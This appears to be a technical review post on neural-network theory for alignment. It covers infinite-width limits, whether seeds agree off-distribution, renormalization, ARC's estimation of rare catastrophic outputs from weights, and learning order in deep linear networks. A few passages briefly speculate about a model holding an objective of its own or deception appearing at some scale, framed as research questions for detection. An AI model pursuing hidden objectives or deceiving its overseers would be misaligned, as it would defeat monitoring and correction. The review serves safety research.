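μP says how to scale a deep network but not what the network will learn. For that, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, adapted dynamical mean-field theory, a method that physicists had developed for large systems that change over time. It replaces the weights with a few kinds of order parameter for each layer ℓ:

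- The feature kernel Φ^ℓ(x, t; x′, s) is the average, over the neurons in the layer, of the product of their activations on input x at time t and on input x′ at time s. It measures how similarly the layer represents the two inputs.
- The gradient kernel G^ℓ is the same average for the slopes of the output with respect to the neurons. It is large if nudging the same neurons would alter the output on both inputs.
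- Two response kernels, A^ℓ and B^ℓ, record how the signals passing forward and backward through the network affect each other. They are needed because both signals pass through the same weights.

At every moment of training, the NTK is the sum, over all layers, of the layer's feature kernel times the next layer's gradient kernel. With this NTK, the same equation for df/dt as before gives the output on any input.

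The equations are circular because, given the kernels, each neuron behaves like an independent draw from a known random process, and the kernels are themselves averages over those draws. Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore start from a guess, simulate a sample of neurons, recompute the kernels from the sample, and repeat until the kernels stop changing. They tested the method on a network with three hidden layers that learned ten images from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. The predicted kernels matched those of real networks almost perfectly from a width of about 500. In a linear network with five hidden layers, the full theory stayed close to the actual course of training, while the fixed kernel and two other common approximations drifted away from it.

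The number γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. It corresponds to 1/α, so γ₀ = 0 gives the lazy regime and γ₀ = 1 gives the limit that Yang and Hu derived. In the example where the network pretrained on pictures of the cushion, γ₀ was 1. Bordelon and Pehlevan's formula for linear networks multiplies the cushion's part of the kernel by √(1 + γ₀²), so with the same data and labels, the answer flips from cat to dog once γ₀ exceeds 0.75.

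### What the limit could say about objectives

In principle, such a limit determines the whole learned function from the training data, the scaling and the learning rate. We could use it to work out which behaviour training selects and what the network does on any input, including untested and off-distribution ones. If the network behaves as though it had an objective, the function includes that behaviour too.

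The feature kernel might help locate an agent's objective. If the agent has a single internal representation of a goal that it can reach by several routes, some layer should represent situations that call for different routes similarly, and more similarly than before training. But this similarity is weak evidence, because a network could also represent two situations alike for reasons unrelated to any goal. Φ also averages over all the neurons in a layer, so a small group of neurons that strongly influences the agent's choices might barely affect it.

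The equations are hard to solve in practice because they contain every training example at every time step. With P examples and T steps, Bordelon and Pehlevan's method takes time proportional to P³T³, while training a network of width n takes time proportional to Pn²T. Solving the equations is therefore faster than training only if the width is larger than PT. For 50,000 examples and 10,000 steps, PT is 500 million, while the language model GPT-3 has a width of 12,288. A single feature kernel would have about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ entries, roughly a million times the number of parameters in a large language model.

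A gas can be described with a handful of order parameters, but describing a network trained on realistic data can take more order parameters than the network has weights. Mei and colleagues obtained short descriptions because their artificial data was symmetric. Linearity also helps. Yang and Hu could compute the infinitely wide word2vec network exactly because it is linear, and an infinitely wide linear network behaves like a finite one whose width is the number of inputs plus the number of outputs. Bordelon and Pehlevan suggest that averaging over the data, or using each example only once, might reduce the computation required. They also cite a modified form of gradient descent for which others have computed the infinite-width limit on all of CIFAR-10.

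This may also be the wrong limit for language models. The theory lets the width go to infinity while the number of examples and steps stays fixed, and Bordelon and Pehlevan warn that it may break down if those numbers grow too. Language models have widths in the thousands and train on trillions of tokens. Simon and colleagues think a theory of such models probably needs limits in which the data and the model grow together.

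Training a particular network and observing its behavior usually takes less compute than solving its infinite-width limit. The limit is more useful for general predictions that do not require solving it.

### Do runs with different seeds agree?

One such prediction concerns the random seed, the number used to generate a network's random starting weights. Yang and Hu prove that the network's output becomes deterministic in any feature-learning limit. Two very wide networks that differ only in their starting weights should therefore learn nearly the same function, and agree on off-distribution inputs as well as familiar ones. In many experiments the seed also sets the order of the training examples. Yang and Hu hold that order fixed, and in the theorem of Mei and colleagues its effect disappears only as the training steps become very small.

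If training runs behave the same way off-distribution, a safety test of one model is informative about every model trained by the same recipe. If they behave differently when a proxy cue fails, developers have to test each run separately, and no theory that predicts a single outcome can be correct for those networks.

Most of the evidence for agreement comes from comparing networks of different widths. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers and language models with μP. On a simple image task with five million images, networks only 128 wide behaved almost like much wider ones through a full pass over the data. Similar agreement required a width of about 512 on ImageNet, a harder image dataset, and about 4,000 on a Wikipedia text dataset. The networks' outputs on individual test examples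 and their internal kernels also agreed across widths.

On the harder tasks, narrow networks eventually did worse than the infinite-width limit, and the width needed to match it kept rising as training continued. Part of the gap came from the random seed, whose contribution to the variance of the output shrank in proportion to 1/n for networks of width n. Averaging many narrow networks removed that part, but the average still did worse than one wide network. When Vyas and colleagues trained on the same images many times over, errors on the test set converged with width, but errors on the training set did not.

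These test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the experiments don't show whether wide networks agree off-distribution. McCoy, Min and Linzen had examined that question in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by fine-tuning 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies shared their pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the new last layer and the order of the examples. Their accuracy on ordinary test sentences ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent. McCoy and colleagues then tried pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which share all their words although neither follows from the other. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from zero to 66 per cent. The copies differed greatly in how far they relied on shared words, which are a proxy cue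 in this task.

The cat example shows how such scatter can arise. Suppose a linear network has n random hidden neurons and no pretraining, and only its last layer is trained, starting from zero. Training makes the output exactly right on the training pictures for every seed. But for the cat off its cushion, the output averages about 1/9 and still varies between seeds by about 1/√n. Around 13 per cent of seeds misclassify the cat as a dog at a width of 100, compared with about one in 5,000 at a width of 1,000.

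The BERT result does not refute the feature-learning limit, because BERT did not use μP, its width was 768, and the order of the examples varied along with the weights. The scatter might shrink in wider models. But if the variance falls only as 1/n, going from BERT's width to GPT-3's would reduce the typical variation in an output by a factor of four, which may not be enough when two cues are nearly balanced. Training can also amplify small differences, as the e^(CT) factor in the bound allows.

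More recent work has mostly compared the internal representations of different models. Simon and colleagues cite many findings that networks with different seeds, and even different architectures, learn similar representations. They also cite a 2026 result by Gröger and colleagues that this apparent convergence depends heavily on the similarity measure, and they list the question as open. Even an agreed measure would not settle the question for alignment, because two networks can represent the cushion in the same way but weight it differently in the answer.

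### The Discretization Hypothesis

All of this work assumes what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. They compare it to solving a differential equation on a grid, where a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes more computation. Width and depth would determine how fine the grid is, and perhaps the learning rate and the amount of data would too. If the hypothesis is right, being finite typically makes a network perform worse, and its only benefit is saving resources. Finding a general benefit of finite size that no other method can provide would falsify the hypothesis.

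The results of Vyas and colleagues mostly support the hypothesis, since wider networks did better when each example appeared only once. With repeated data, wider networks sometimes did worse. That would count against the hypothesis only if nothing else, such as stopping training earlier, could give the same benefit as using a narrower network. For depth, *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) proves a simple case. In linear networks where each layer adds a small change to its input, the trained network approaches its infinitely deep limit with an error of about 1/√depth.

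However, there may be several infinite networks to approximate. Simon and colleagues describe two ways to take depth to infinity, one that multiplies each layer's contribution by 1/depth and one that multiplies it by 1/√depth. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, reach qualitatively different solutions in the two limits, and it is not yet clear which limit is more important.

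The hypothesis is also about performance, but a finite network could match its limit's loss almost exactly and still resolve a conflict between cues differently. Alignment needs the stronger claim that the two resolve such conflicts in the same way. To test this, researchers could repeat the BERT experiment under μP at several widths, with the order of the examples fixed, and check whether the scatter on the swapped sentences shrinks towards zero.

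## Finite-width corrections and renormalization

If practical networks are finite approximations to infinite ones, we need to know how much the two differ. Physicists usually estimate the difference by solving the infinite case and then adding corrections in powers of 1/n, where n is the width. For a network with random weights, the first corrections are easy to work out.

### Why wide random networks are nearly Gaussian

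Before training, each neuron in the lazy network with one hidden layer, f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ vⱼ φ(uⱼx), contributes an independent random number with mean zero. By the central limit theorem, a suitably scaled sum of such numbers approaches a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) as more are added, almost regardless of how each number is distributed. The infinitely wide network's output is therefore exactly Gaussian over random choices of the weights.

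Cumulants measure how far a distribution is from a Gaussian. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. For a variable X with mean zero, the fourth is

κ₄ = E[X⁴] − 3(E[X²])²

where E denotes an average. All cumulants beyond the second are zero for a Gaussian. Cumulants also add up when one adds independent variables, so the kth cumulant of f is n × (1/√n)^k = n^(1−k/2) times that of a single neuron's contribution. The odd ones vanish here by symmetry. The fourth shrinks as 1/n and the sixth as 1/n², which is where the powers of 1/n come from.

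For example, suppose the input is 1, the weights have variance 1, and each neuron passes its input on unchanged. Each neuron's contribution is then a product of two Gaussian numbers, which has a fourth cumulant of 6, so the output's fourth cumulant is 6/n. At a width of 100, the average of f⁴ is 3.06, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

### How depth magnifies the corrections

With one hidden layer, the corrections are tiny. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, 2021) follows the distribution from layer to layer to see how depth changes them. The calculation is short for ReLU neurons, which pass on positive sums and replace negative ones with zero.

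Let every layer have n neurons, and let the random weights have variance c/n. For a fixed input, once we know the activations in one layer, the sums arriving at the next layer's neurons are independent Gaussians with a common variance G. A ReLU halves a Gaussian's mean square because the Gaussian is positive half the time, so each layer of an infinitely wide network multiplies G by exactly c/2. If c is 1.8, G falls to about 0.5 per cent of its initial value after 50 layers, and if c is 2.2, it grows 117-fold. G stays constant only when c = 2. Physicists use the term criticality for this boundary between decay and growth, and tuning a network to it keeps deep layers usable at the start of training.

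At finite width, a layer averages over only n neurons, so the factor by which it multiplies G is random. At criticality this factor has mean 1 and variance 5/n. The factors of different layers are independent, so after L hidden layers the variance of G, divided by its squared mean, is

(1 + 5/n)^L − 1 ≈ 5L/n

Here are four cases:

| Width n | Hidden layers L | L/n | First correction, 5L/n | Exact value |
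|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4 | 1/64 | 0.078 | 0.080 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 0.625 | 0.857 |
| 256 | 256 | 1 | 5 | 140 |

The first two networks have very different sizes but behave almost identically because they have the same ratio of depth to width. In the third, the standard deviation of G is 93 per cent of its mean, so two random seeds can easily produce signals of different strength. For the last network, the first correction is useless. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* uses L/n both to measure the size of the corrections and as the cutoff beyond which the expansion stops working.

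*Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) argues that the leading correction, of order L/n (the ratio of depth to width), adds the representation learning missing from the lazy limit. It also argues that successful networks are both wide and deep, with L/n fairly small but not zero.

This route to feature learning differs from μP, in which features move even at infinite width. The expansion is reliable only while the correction is small, so it describes networks whose features have moved a little. The difference between practically zero and 43 per cent on the word2vec analogies is too large to treat as a small correction. The feature-learning limits look like a better starting point for studying what a network comes to represent after long pretraining.

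### Renormalization in a chain of magnets

Renormalization is a way of finding out which details of a system still matter when one looks at it from further away. The simplest example is a long row of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. Neighbours tend to agree, with a strength J that is larger at low temperatures. To coarsen the description, we remove every second magnet by summing over its two possible directions. What remains is a row of the same kind, with twice the spacing and a new strength J′:

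tanh J′ = (tanh J)²

Starting from J = 1, repeating the step gives 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. The strength flows to zero, which is a fixed point because the step leaves J = 0 unchanged. From far enough away, all such rows look like collections of independent magnets, whatever their original strength, which is a simple case of universality. A flat sheet of magnets also has a fixed point at an intermediate strength, where it undergoes a phase transition and looks the same at every scale.

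A random network's layers behave somewhat like these steps. The variance G shrinks or grows from layer to layer unless c = 2. The similarity between two inputs also changes from layer to layer. In the cat example, a training cat and the cat off its cushion have a similarity of 1/9, on a scale where identical inputs score 1. In an infinitely wide ReLU network at criticality, this rises to 0.38 after one hidden layer, then 0.53 and 0.63, and continues towards 1, so the difference between the two pictures slowly disappears.

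But a random layer removes other differences too. The cosine similarity between a training cat and a training dog starts at −1 and moves to 0, 0.32 and 0.49. In the row of magnets, each step discards detail at the shortest distance, and the remaining magnets keep exactly the statistics they had before. A random layer discards differences between inputs whether or not the label depends on them. During training, the data and labels influence which differences survive, an influence that a recursion for random weights leaves out. The physicist also applies the same step each time, while a trained network's layers all differ.

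### Networks as fields

More generally, a network with random weights is analogous to a statistical field theory. A field assigns a number to every point in space, and a statistical field theory assigns a probability to every possible field. A network assigns a number to every possible input, so choosing its weights at random also produces a random field. At infinite width this is a free theory, in which particles don't interact. The higher cumulants at finite width correspond to interactions between particles, and physicists can calculate them with the same diagrams. People often call this a correspondence with quantum field theory, but the proposals involve nothing quantum, as a reply under the post *Renormalization Redux* confirms.

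Renormalizing such a field requires deciding what counts as fine detail. *Renormalization Redux* contrasts the renormalization flow through a network's layers, described in Roberts, Yaida and Hanin's book, with a flow that Halverson and colleagues defined over the network's inputs. In the flow over inputs, the scale is a property of the data, such as the range of brightness in an image, and the network's function should have no finer detail than the images allow.

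Howard and colleagues made a third choice in 2024, using Kenneth Wilson's version of renormalization. They applied it to regression with a Gaussian process, the random function that an infinitely wide network computes. They treated the patterns that regression cannot learn from the available data as the fine details. In the earlier example with 100 random signs, suppose the kernel spreads half of the target's expected variance over the 100 single signs and half over the 4,950 products of two signs. After 500 examples, regression can have learned at most about a tenth of a typical product. We can therefore delete the products from the theory and add their variance to the noise. The shorter theory has 100 terms instead of 5,050 and predicts nearly the same results for the single signs. The amount of data sets the scale, because regression can learn more patterns from more data.

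This construction is neat and, unlike the flow through layers, connects directly to what a network learns. But its simple form still assumes a fixed kernel and treats whatever it removes as noise. A rare behaviour that the network can barely learn from the data would be among the first things removed.

### The PIBBSS agenda

In 2025 Lauren Greenspan, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira proposed using renormalization to interpret trained networks. They worked at PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. They distinguish implicit renormalization, which a network performs on its data as it learns or computes, from explicit renormalization, which a researcher performs on the network to get a description people can understand.

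One of the agenda's two nearer-term programmes would build small networks whose correct scales are known in advance, and compare the rival kinds of flow on them. The other would look for better features than sparse autoencoders find. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, but these entries often fail to match the steps of the network's computation. Later programmes would look for safety guarantees. An engineer can design a bridge without quantum mechanics because the small scale affects the large one only through a few quantities. If a network had a similar separation of scales, one might be able to isolate or constrain some behaviours without understanding everything underneath them. Greenspan, Vaintrob and Teixeira leave open whether anything as abstract as deception would show up at a scale of its own.

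So far the agenda's public output is mainly explanatory posts, a roadmap and a call for collaborators. None of these demonstrates a renormalization method that explains a language model's behaviour or beats sparse autoencoders. The most encouraging experiments that *Renormalization Redux* cites came from outside the group. Berman and colleagues found that renormalized models of networks trained on handwritten digits predicted significantly better than the plain NTK limit. *Renormalization Redux* warns that this probably won't carry over to harder tasks, because these digits can be learned from correlations alone.

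The main objection is that networks have no obvious notion of distance. The spins in a magnet interact with their neighbours, so "short-range detail" has a definite meaning. In a fully connected layer, every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, and renumbering the neurons changes nothing. A commenter on *Renormalization Redux* raised a related worry, using the example of a complete chemical record of a tiger, divided into small cells and shuffled. A field theory might recover the tiger's overall thermodynamics from this record, but the commenter questioned whether it could find the organs.

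One reply is to define closeness by something other than position, as Howard and colleagues do with learnability. The answer under the post instead draws an analogy to semiconductors, where physicists treat the regular crystal as a smooth background, the nearest few impurities as individual objects, and all the distant impurities as noise. Someone interpreting a network might likewise pick out the few circuits that matter for one behaviour and use field theory only for the rest. This seems sensible, but it leaves the hard part to other methods. If a model had an objective of its own, the circuits behind it would presumably be among the impurities, and someone would have to find them before field theory could help.

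### Estimating rare outputs from the weights

Cumulants have a use in safety that doesn't depend on a notion of scale. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, wants to predict how often a model will do something terrible without waiting for it to happen. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) sets out the conjecture behind this work, the matching sampling principle. Roughly, whenever a network's average behaviour can be estimated by running it on random inputs, some method that analyses the network's internal workings should do at least as well. ARC calls such methods mechanistic.

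Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested this on fully connected ReLU networks with random weights at the critical variance, 2/n. They fix one network's weights and average over inputs, each a vector of independent Gaussian numbers, whereas Roberts, Yaida and Hanin fix the input and average over weights. This is closer to the position of an auditor, who has one model and many possible inputs.

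The algorithm estimates the mean output of the network without running it. It starts from the cumulants of the inputs, which are all zero except the variances. It calculates exactly how multiplying by a layer's weights changes the cumulants, but it has to approximate the effect of the ReLU. For instance, a Gaussian sum with mean 0 and variance 1 has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34 after the ReLU, and it is no longer Gaussian, so nonzero higher cumulants appear. The algorithm keeps joint cumulants of up to K neurons, discards most of the rest, and repeats the process for each layer.

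For a fixed depth, the mean squared error falls as 1/n^K. Getting this rate requires special treatment of cumulants in which the same neuron appears twice, such as its variance, because they do not shrink with width as the others do. When Wu and colleagues removed this treatment, the error stopped falling with width.

They proved that their best version needs about n times less computation than sampling for the same accuracy, provided that the required accuracy is high enough, the depth is fixed and the nonlinearity is a polynomial. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the advantage over sampling was around 1,000-fold with two hidden layers and 10- to 100-fold with four. With eight hidden layers, the method fell behind sampling once K reached 4. These figures count arithmetic operations. The method is often slower than sampling in running time because nobody has optimised the code.

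The results on rare outputs matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the sum exceeds 3, which made the average output the probability of a rare event. They compared the method with drawing 5,695 samples, which takes about the same compute. For events with a probability of roughly two in a million, the method's relative error was under 30 per cent. That many samples would have only about a 1 per cent chance of containing even one such event, and sampling would need about six million to be as accurate. The method beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly a hundred times rarer.

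This is directly relevant to estimating how often rare, severe failures occur. Because the estimate comes from the weights, the method can account for failures that have never happened.

### Depth, and then training

Depth is the first obstacle, as Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows as (L/n)^K, where L/n is the ratio of depth to width. The same ratio governs the corrections in random networks generally. In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a public contest on the problem. The first phase was a hard test, using networks 256 wide and 32 deep, a ratio of 1/8. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries mostly relied on variants of sampling. In response, the organisers changed the networks to 1,024 wide and 16 deep. This cut the ratio to 1/64, the same as in a network 256 wide with four hidden layers.

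*A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's unofficial survey, reports one entrant's measurements, in which the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at a depth of 4 to 1.3-fold at a depth of 32. The fourth-order version ran out of memory. The survey covers only the entries that people chose to write up, and the leaders of the public ranking had published nothing.

The more serious limit is that all these guarantees are for random networks, while deployed networks are trained. The method works because random weights make activations nearly Gaussian, so low-order cumulants carry most of the information. Training can put information in higher-order cumulants instead. Suppose it produces three neurons a, b and c, where a and b are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and c always equals ab. Any two of the three are independent, so every covariance between them is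 zero. An algorithm that tracks only means and covariances would put the probability of all three being +1 at 1/8, but it is 1/4. If the same kind of relation linked ten neurons, the joint cumulants of fewer than ten of them would not reveal it. A layer of 256 neurons has about 10²⁴ tenth-order cumulant entries, so tracking all of them is infeasible.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the random case to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimator after every step of training, using "advice" about which higher-order terms have become important. ARC wants to follow training as it happens because a finished network might be impossible to analyse. Most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and the same could in principle be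 true of a network's weights.

There is only a little evidence from trained networks. *Competing with sampling* reports progress on trained networks with two layers. An earlier ARC project estimated the probabilities of rare outputs in transformers with one to four layers, and the talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods with access to the model's internals beat naive sampling in this setting. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the smaller network stopped being random as it learned.

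Full understanding is further off. In *AlgZoo*, according to Hilton (2026), the largest trained model that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied seriously has 432, and ARC failed to understand it fully. Full understanding is a higher standard than estimating one average, but the failure suggests that training can pack a lot of structure into a small network.

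ARC also had a stronger conjecture, which has now failed. With N samples, the squared error of sampling falls as 1/N, so its sum over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic method always does slightly better, enough to make the corresponding sum finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports several problems where this holds, along with a counterexample to the general claim. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample, and Hilton and colleagues checked it in the proof-checking language Lean. It does not refute the matching sampling principle, and they count it as only slight evidence against that principle.

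However, it does remove a useful criterion. "Mechanistic" still has no formal definition, and a strict advantage over sampling would have been a precise substitute that AI systems could search for. Without that criterion, people have to judge whether a proposed method really analyses the network or just samples it indirectly.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) eventually hopes to estimate a powerful model's probability of catastrophic failure and train the model to reduce that estimate. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes what is still missing. ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning learned structure into advice. It also needs a way to handle real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, which follow no known formula. Finally, although such an estimator could work without knowledge of the model's objective, someone has to define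 catastrophe as a mathematical function of the model's outputs or their consequences.

Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, thinks it very likely that good explanations of trained networks exist, but less than 50 per cent likely that finding them is tractable. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

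## Deep linear networks and the order in which concepts are learned

The Alignment Research Center hopes to follow networks through training, which is already possible with pen and paper for deep linear networks. A deep linear network has at least two layers of weights, and each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs unchanged. The weight matrices multiply into a single matrix, so the extra layers add nothing to what the network can compute. But they change how it learns, because the size of a training step in one layer depends on the weights in the others.

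### One equation for each pattern

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case of two weight matrices. The output is W₂W₁x, the loss is the squared error, and gradient flow gives

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁),  τ dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

Here Σ is the input-output correlation matrix, which records how strongly each input correlates with each output in the training data, and τ sets the unit of time. The equations assume whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

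Any matrix splits into a sum of simple pieces, which mathematicians call its singular value decomposition:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece, or mode, pairs a pattern v across the inputs with a pattern u across the outputs. Its singular value s measures how strongly the two go together in the data.

Suppose that the initial weights already line up with these modes, so that each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer. The modes then never interfere with each other. Let p be the strength of a mode's connection into the hidden layer and q the strength of its connection out:

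τ dp/dt = q(s − pq),  τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

The difference p² − q² never changes, so if p and q start equal they stay equal. Their product a = pq is the strength with which the network reproduces the mode, and it obeys

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The same equation describes a population growing towards a fixed limit. Starting from a₀, its solution is

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ))

At first *a* barely grows, because its growth rate is proportional to its own size. It then climbs quickly and levels off at *s*. It reaches *s*/2 at time (τ/2*s*) ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1).

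With a starting strength of 0.001, a mode with s = 3 reaches half its final strength at about 1.3τ, and a mode with s = 1 does so at about 3.5τ. When the stronger mode is halfway, the weaker one is at 1.4 per cent of its final strength. The stronger mode rises from 10 to 90 per cent of its final strength in 0.73τ. If both modes start from a millionth instead, they reach half strength at about 2.5τ and 6.9τ, but each still takes the same time to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. Small initial weights therefore produce long plateaus with sudden steps between them. In a network with a single weight matrix, every mode that starts from zero reaches half strength at 0.69τ, whatever its value of s, so the order in which the deep network learns these modes comes from its depth.

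In practice, initial weights are random and do not line up with the modes. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that the formula was still a good approximation for linear networks with small random weights. They also trained a nonlinear network on 32 items with 1,000 features each, and its modes followed similar curves. They warn that this result probably depends on the problem.

### Animals and plants first

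In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), the same three researchers used the solution to explain how children acquire concepts. Children generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones. Simulated networks had shown the same order, but no one could say exactly why.

A variant of their smallest example illustrates the explanation. The network receives one of four items (canary, salmon, oak or rose) and must output its properties. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. The strongest mode, with s = √7 ≈ 2.65, contains what all four share. The next, with s = √3 ≈ 1.73, separates animals from plants. Two modes with s = 1 separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. From a starting strength of 0.001, the strongest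 mode reaches half its final strength at about 1.5τ, the next at 2.2τ, and the last two at 3.5τ.

The predicted answer to "can a salmon fly?" is the sum of contributions from three modes. Once all three are fully learned, the shared mode adds 1/4, because one item in four flies, the animal mode adds another 1/4, and the mode for canary against salmon subtracts 1/2, which gives the correct answer of zero. But the network learns the subtraction last, so the prediction climbs to about 0.38 at 2.6τ before it falls back. During the climb, the error on this question grows even though the total loss is steadily falling. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who insist that worms have bones, which nobody has taught them. They prove that a network with one weight matrix never makes this kind of error.

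A false belief found when testing a model partway through training may disappear with further training. Some answers may also not improve even while the loss falls steadily.

To generate larger datasets, they placed items at the tips of a branching tree and passed each feature down it, with a small chance of flipping along each branch, as in evolution. Broader distinctions had larger singular values, so deep networks learn them first. However, the order depends on the data's statistics rather than on breadth itself. If categories in the middle of the tree are unusually different from one another, as when birds and fish have opposite features, the distinctions between them can have the largest singular values.

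A weak distinction may also never emerge from noise. Suppose a dataset has N_o items and N_f features, and K_o of the items form a category because they tend to share K_f of the features. Saxe and colleagues found that a deep linear network learns the category only if

C = SNR × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

is greater than 1, where SNR measures how much more common the shared features are inside the category than outside. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items sharing 40 features has C = 1.26. With only 30 items it has C = 0.95, and the network does not learn it at all. Nothing in the formula reflects how much a distinction matters to people. A rule that applies to few situations could fall below the threshold even if breaking it would be a disaster.

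### When the cushion takes everything

We can test how this kind of learning treats a proxy cue using the cat example, which has five weak cues of strength 1 and the cushion at strength 2. In the lazy regime, the network's output for a cat off its cushion was +1/9.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a network that turns each weight into a difference of squares, wᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ². It behaves like a linear network in which every input has its own hidden neurons. Let every pᵢ and qᵢ start at α. All the weights wᵢ then start at zero, and under gradient flow the weight on a cue of strength xᵢ is

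wᵢ = 2α² sinh(xᵢz)

where z grows with the accumulated error and is the same for every cue. Training stops when the weights fit the labels. If α is large, z stays small, and sinh(xᵢz) is close to xᵢz. The weights are then proportional to the strengths of the cues, as in the lazy regime. If α is tiny, z has to become large, and sinh then grows exponentially. By the time the cushion's p² has grown a hundredfold, each weak cue's has grown only tenfold.

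| Starting weight α | Each weak cue | Proxy cue | Output for a cat off its cushion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.222 | +0.11 |
| 0.26 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.355 | −0.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.483 | −0.93 |
| Towards 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

All five rows have zero training loss. The network's output changes sign at α² = 1/15. As the initial weights approach zero, the animal's effect on the output vanishes, and the network classifies the cat as a dog with high confidence.

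Woodworth and colleagues proved that, for any α, training finds the weights that minimise a particular penalty among those that fit the labels. For large α, this penalty approaches the sum of the squared weights, which favours spreading weight over many cues. For small α, it approaches the sum of their absolute values. The cushion alone fits the labels with a total weight of 1/2, while the weak cues need a total of 1, so a small α favours the cushion. In general, α may have to be exponentially small to get close to this limit, which could make it hard to reach in experiments.

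Whether small initial weights make a network rely on a single strong proxy depends on the architecture. In a fully connected linear network, every hidden neuron receives all six cues. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, prove that when such a network starts from tiny weights, its neurons first align with the strongest mode of the input-output correlation. In the cat example's training data, the only mode is the whole pattern (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2), so the network learns the cushion and the animal at the same time. The final weights are proportional to this pattern, and the output for the cat off its cushion is again +1/9.

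The loss function matters too. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in correct answers. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) shows that with such losses, networks like the one in the table reach the small-α solution even from large initial weights if training continues forever, so the cushion would eventually dominate in every row. All these results describe gradient flow, however, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) argues that the noise in real training steps can erase some of the dependence on initial weights. Simon and colleagues cite work in which greater depth, more noise from small batches of examples and a penalty on large weights all strengthen the tendency to learn a few components first.

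### From one saddle to the next

Plateaus and sudden drops in the loss also appear in nonlinear networks. The usual explanation is saddle points, where the loss is flat to first order but still decreases in some direction. Training slows near a saddle, eventually moves in a direction that lowers the loss, and may then reach another saddle.

Zhang and colleagues explain why this sequence goes from simple functions to complex ones. A wide network can compute the same function as a narrow one, for example when two of its neurons have equal weights. Such neurons receive equal gradients, so they stay equal under gradient flow and act as one. The best solution for one neuron is therefore also a point in the wide network where the gradient is zero, typically a saddle. Training can move from there to a solution that effectively uses two neurons, then three, and so on. What counts as simple depends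 on the architecture. Linear networks add one mode at a time, ReLU networks add bends to their function, and attention models add attention heads.

In linear networks, the delays between learning steps come from differences in the strengths of the modes in the data. In networks whose neurons are quadratic in their incoming weights, the delays can instead come from random differences between the neurons at initialization, so the data alone would not determine when each step happens.

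This picture has gaps. Huang and Deng point out that the proof that deep linear networks have saddles but no bad local minima covers squared error and does not extend to cross-entropy. In deeper networks, some saddles are also so flat that gradient descent may have trouble leaving them. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) analyses how deep ReLU networks first escape from weights near zero. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times the others, a factor of two at layer 16. This is a preference for simple solutions, but not a very strong one.

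Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turn the idea into a procedure for predicting which feature comes next in a network with one hidden layer. At the start all neurons are dormant, with weights near zero. Each dormant neuron i climbs a utility function

Uᵢ = E[fᵢ(x) r(x)]

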